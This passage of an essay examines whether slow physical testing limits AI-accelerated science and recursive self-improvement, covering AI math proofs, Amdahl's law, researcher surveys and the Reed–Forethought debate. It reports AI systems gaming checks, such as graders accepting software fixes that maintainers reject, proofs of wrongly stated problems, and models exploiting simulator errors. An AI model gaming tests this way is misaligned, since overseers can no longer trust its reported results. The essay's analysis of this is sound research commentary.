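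Most mathematics isn't written in Lean, however, so checking it is slow. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, some of them partial. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% (about 156) came with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the number at 127. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the papers, many of which are over 100 pages long. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so paying an expert to read one of the papers could easily cost more than producing it.

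Lean also can't check whether somebody translated the problem correctly. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some are valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. The 20-metre lens passed because of the same fault.

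A cheap check doesn't guarantee a solution either. OpenAI's agents had tried about 4,000 problems, so they got results on roughly 9%.

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports no acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology comparable to that in mathematics. The contrast fits the verifier's law, but the fields also differ in other ways. Models learn from text, and proofs are text, whereas much of a biologist's laboratory work is never written down. AI companies have also put much effort into mathematics. And protein design has improved quickly even though its final check is physical, largely because of an archive of past measurements. The cost of checking is therefore one of several causes of the gap.

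### How many verdicts fit into a year

Slow checks do the most harm when each test depends on the result of the one before. If every test takes a fixed time and has to wait for the previous result, the number of tests in a year is simply the length of the year divided by the time per test:

| Time per verdict | Example | Verdicts in a year, one after another | Time for 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
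| 10 seconds | testing a short program | 3.2 million | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2 hours | building and testing a toy robot | 4,380 | 40 hours |
| 4 months | having a new chip made | 3 | 6 years 8 months |
| 3 years | a large drug trial, including finding patients | one every three years | 60 years |

Twenty tests are enough to find one possibility among a million, if each test rules out half of those that remain. An AI coding agent could run twenty tests one after another within minutes, but a drug company would need decades.

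Running tests in parallel shortens the wait. Suppose an engineer wants the thinnest wall that holds a certain pressure, out of a million possible thicknesses, and each round of testing takes four months. Testing one wall per round, always in the middle of the remaining range, takes 20 rounds, or six years and eight months. Testing nine walls per round can cut the range to a tenth each time, so the search takes six rounds, or two years. With 999 walls per round, it takes two rounds, or eight months.

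The number of tests needed rises from 20 to 54 and then to 1,998. Testing at this scale is affordable for proteins, which laboratories make in batches, but not for advanced chips, which need expensive new masks each time.

Parallel tests also work only if the engineer knows in advance what to vary. The agent whose wheeled robot got stuck on the bumps had no reason to try rotating legs until it learned from a video that the wheels were slipping. If it had built a hundred robots at once with slightly different wheels, they might all have got stuck.

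Choosing better tests reduces the number of rounds without requiring extra builds. If each design has an independent 15% chance of working and the team tries again after each failure, it needs 6.7 builds on average. With a 50% chance, it needs two. At four months per build, the average time falls from about 27 months to eight.

### Amdahl's law

Thinking, drawing and simulating also take time, and AI can speed these up enormously. How much the whole project gains depends on the part that stays slow. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about programs that run on many processors, and the rule now has his name. If physical tests take a share *f* of a project's time, and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, then

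speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Take a project in which tests account for 30% of the time. If everything else becomes instant, the project still takes 30% as long as before, so it can't be more than 1/0.3, or 3.3, times as fast. Most of that gain comes early:

| Everything else becomes | Tests as slow as before | Tests take half the time | Tests take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 2.7 | 4.5 | 10 |
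| 100 times as fast | 3.3 | 6.4 | 27 |
| instant | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |

If the tests take as long as before, making the rest of the work 100 times as fast instead of 10 makes little difference. At 100 times, tests take up 98% of the remaining time, so any further money is best spent on speeding them up. A project whose tests would have taken 3% of the time without AI could still become 33 times as fast.

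The formula treats the amount of testing as fixed, which makes the bound too strict if an AI can replace some tests with calculation. If ten times as much calculation lets a team drop two of its three rounds of tests, the 30% falls to 10% and the bound rises from 3.3 to 10. The bound can also be too generous, because a team that designs faster may attempt harder projects, which are less likely to succeed and need more rounds of testing.

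### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists already report something like this in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 researchers in Britain and the United States conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work over the past two years. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while 25% had a shrinking one.

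Only some of that shift is towards physical tests. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the researchers named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

Nearly half of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking its output. A typical researcher still keeps most of the saving, since a quarter of the seven hours saved is less than two. Checking usually means reading a proof or code in mathematics or computer science, but Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that in a physical field it means running the experiment.

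The survey recorded people's impressions and had no comparison group without AI. Hall adds that the researchers came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The survey also didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were, and a backlog of bad ones doesn't slow progress because they aren't worth testing.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and one in ten is right. If AI doubles the supply to 20 ideas a month without improving them, the backlog grows by ten ideas a month and the laboratory still makes one discovery a month. If AI can also pick the better half, so that two of every ten tests succeed, discoveries double with no extra tests. Codreanu is optimistic about AI helping with this choice. But about half of the researchers said that AI pushed them towards safer projects, which would raise the share of tests that succeed but lower the value of each success.

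Two other studies suggest that scientists use AI mainly away from the lab bench. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In a survey of 300 industry leaders reported in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (2026), 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab. The published answers add up to less than 100%, so each leader may have named only one area. If so, almost none of them see the wet lab as the area where AI is most successful, but others may still find it useful there.

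### Why Reed and Catalini expect a slow climb

The larger dispute is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Some forecasters expect this process, running mostly inside data centres, to lead to superintelligence in every field within a year or so.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI confined to a data centre would get better at its tests without getting much better at real-world tasks. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed's argument has three steps. First, models become good at what they practise, and skill in one field carries over poorly to others. Second, the practice material for most jobs doesn't exist, because the internet contains advice about running a company but no complete record of anyone doing it. Third, simulation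 can't fill the gap, because an AI with no access to the real task can't tell whether its simulated practice is helping.

The best evidence for the third step comes from programming, where checks are supposed to be easy. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted. The real pass rate among those accepted fixes was therefore little more than 50%, lower than the 66% for the toy robots at MIT. However, maintainers can reject a working fix because it is badly written, so the two rates don't measure quite the same kind of failure.

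Reed supports the first step by pointing out that AI companies buy many training environments, each of which takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes one observed weakness. If practice on a few tasks taught a model everything else, the companies wouldn't need so many. This is some evidence, but companies would also buy these environments if skills carried over moderately well, because direct practice is usually the quickest way to improve at a particular task.

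Catalini reaches a similar view through the economics of ideas in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*. AI can produce new ideas with almost no effort, but someone has to find out which are right before progress can build on them. Checking takes little effort in mathematics and software, so each result can support the next at machine speed. In frontier science and business strategy, Catalini writes, self-improvement "grinds to a halt".

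That goes too far, because a field with slow tests can still progress at the pace of those tests. Rockets, for example, improve from flight to flight. Checking time also varies within a field. In drug design, a binding test takes two weeks and a trial takes years. Catalini allows an exception for a simulator realistic enough to replace the real test, and expects whoever builds one to open a whole field to rapid progress. The reality gap makes this harder, because the builder needs physical tests to show that the simulator can be trusted.

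### Forethought's reply

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, accepts that a trained model carries over poorly from one field to another. A network trained on chess can't play Go. But the learning method carries over well. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to master both games. Engineers devised the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains, which evolved to help people hunt, can also learn string theory.

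So the AI in the data centre can avoid practising every job if it invents a method that learns each one from as few examples as a person needs. Human learning shows that such a method is possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed far more practice.

Forethought estimates that examples of work for AI to learn from could come quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought expects AI to learn most jobs in competitive industries within a year of the rapid phase of self-improvement.

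Reed answers that nobody could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Forethought replies that digital tasks are already very varied, so researchers could develop a method on programming and mathematics, test whether it also works on computer games and obscure accounting software, and then confirm it on a few physical tasks. The plan is sensible, but the examples offered for it are weaker than they look. AlphaZero shows that one method can work for both chess and Go, but both games have exact rules and can be checked instantly and perfectly. The transformer needed large amounts of new data in each field. The human brain is the best example, but it evolved through millions of years of testing in the physical world.

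AlphaZero learned chess in hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limits how quickly engineers can try each new version on the road. A method that learned more from each mile would have shortened development because it would have needed fewer miles.

### A constant delay and a constant proportion

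Forethought also argues that shortages of data would slow self-improvement without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat better AI takes four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, takes one month. If the shortages make every step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still four times as fast.

This holds for an obstacle that lengthens each step by the same proportion, but not for a physical wait, which adds the same amount of time to each step. If the thinking for three successive steps takes four months, one month and one week, and each step also needs a three-month wait, the steps take seven months, four months and a little over three months. Progress speeds up at first and then settles at about one step every three months, however capable the AI becomes.

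AI research has similar delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Putting a better chip design into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to shorten some of these delays, and companies can adjust an existing model much faster than train a new one. Self-improvement through software alone is therefore the least exposed to slow physical tests, while each improvement in chips has to wait for manufacturing.

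The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI can do the work that people already know how to do. Transformer reports that both mostly accept that experiments which must follow one another will still take time, even with very capable AI. Recordings of 1,000 chemists would teach an AI to do what chemists do, but not which of their untested molecules cures a disease, because the chemists don't know. Forethought concedes that the need for data could significantly delay the first stage, automating AI research, because training on checkable tasks has so far carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

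### What Google DeepMind has seen

Self-improvement should show up first at AI companies. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

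By the end of November, the laboratory had changed its message. In an interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Something may have changed in those weeks, when the company released several models. The two statements could also both be true of the same period. If AI progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out, a large contribution from AI might be keeping the rate steady. Neither statement shows how much checking alone slows progress. The 88% figure shows that people were still involved in most changes, but some of those people may have been deciding what to build instead of checking the result.

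### From cheap checks to physical ones

The forecasts depend on whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones, and the evidence for this is thin and indirect. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. One CAD benchmark also points that way, since Claude Opus 5.5 improved on its predecessor mainly at reconstructing parts from drawings, a task with a definite answer, and much less at creating new parts.

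The robot and protein results, however, suggest that models can learn to design physical things without training on many built examples. General-purpose language models designed toy robots that crossed real obstacles, and proteins that bound real targets about as often as those from specialised systems. The language models' developers probably did not train them on thousands of built robots. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training included, and the models also had help from simulators and structure-prediction programs. A cleaner test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on mathematics and programming, then have a laboratory build designs from both without knowing which copy produced each.

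The alternative is to train directly on physical results, which is becoming feasible for some tests. The laboratories that tested Claude's proteins made 1,320 designs for usable targets. A modest training run of 8,000 attempts would need seven batches of that size. At two weeks per batch, that would take 14 weeks, compared with more than 150 years for brackets. But the model could apply what it had learned to a new batch only six times, and it would learn to make proteins that bind, which is still far from making medicines.

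Automated laboratories could make such batches cheaper and more frequent. R&D World describes a service that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks launched in March 2026. A scientist submits an experiment in plain language, gets a price at once, and has Ginkgo's automated equipment carry it out. Another company, Parallel Bio, is building a laboratory in which robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

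AI can learn more from a few physical results if people use them to correct a checker, such as a simulator, and the AI then practises against it. RoboBuilder used physical results to correct its simulator, although it didn't train the models. Its agents simulated about 95 different robots for every one that people built. If the models were trained on such a simulator, people would have to keep building robots to find the simulator errors that the models had learned to exploit.
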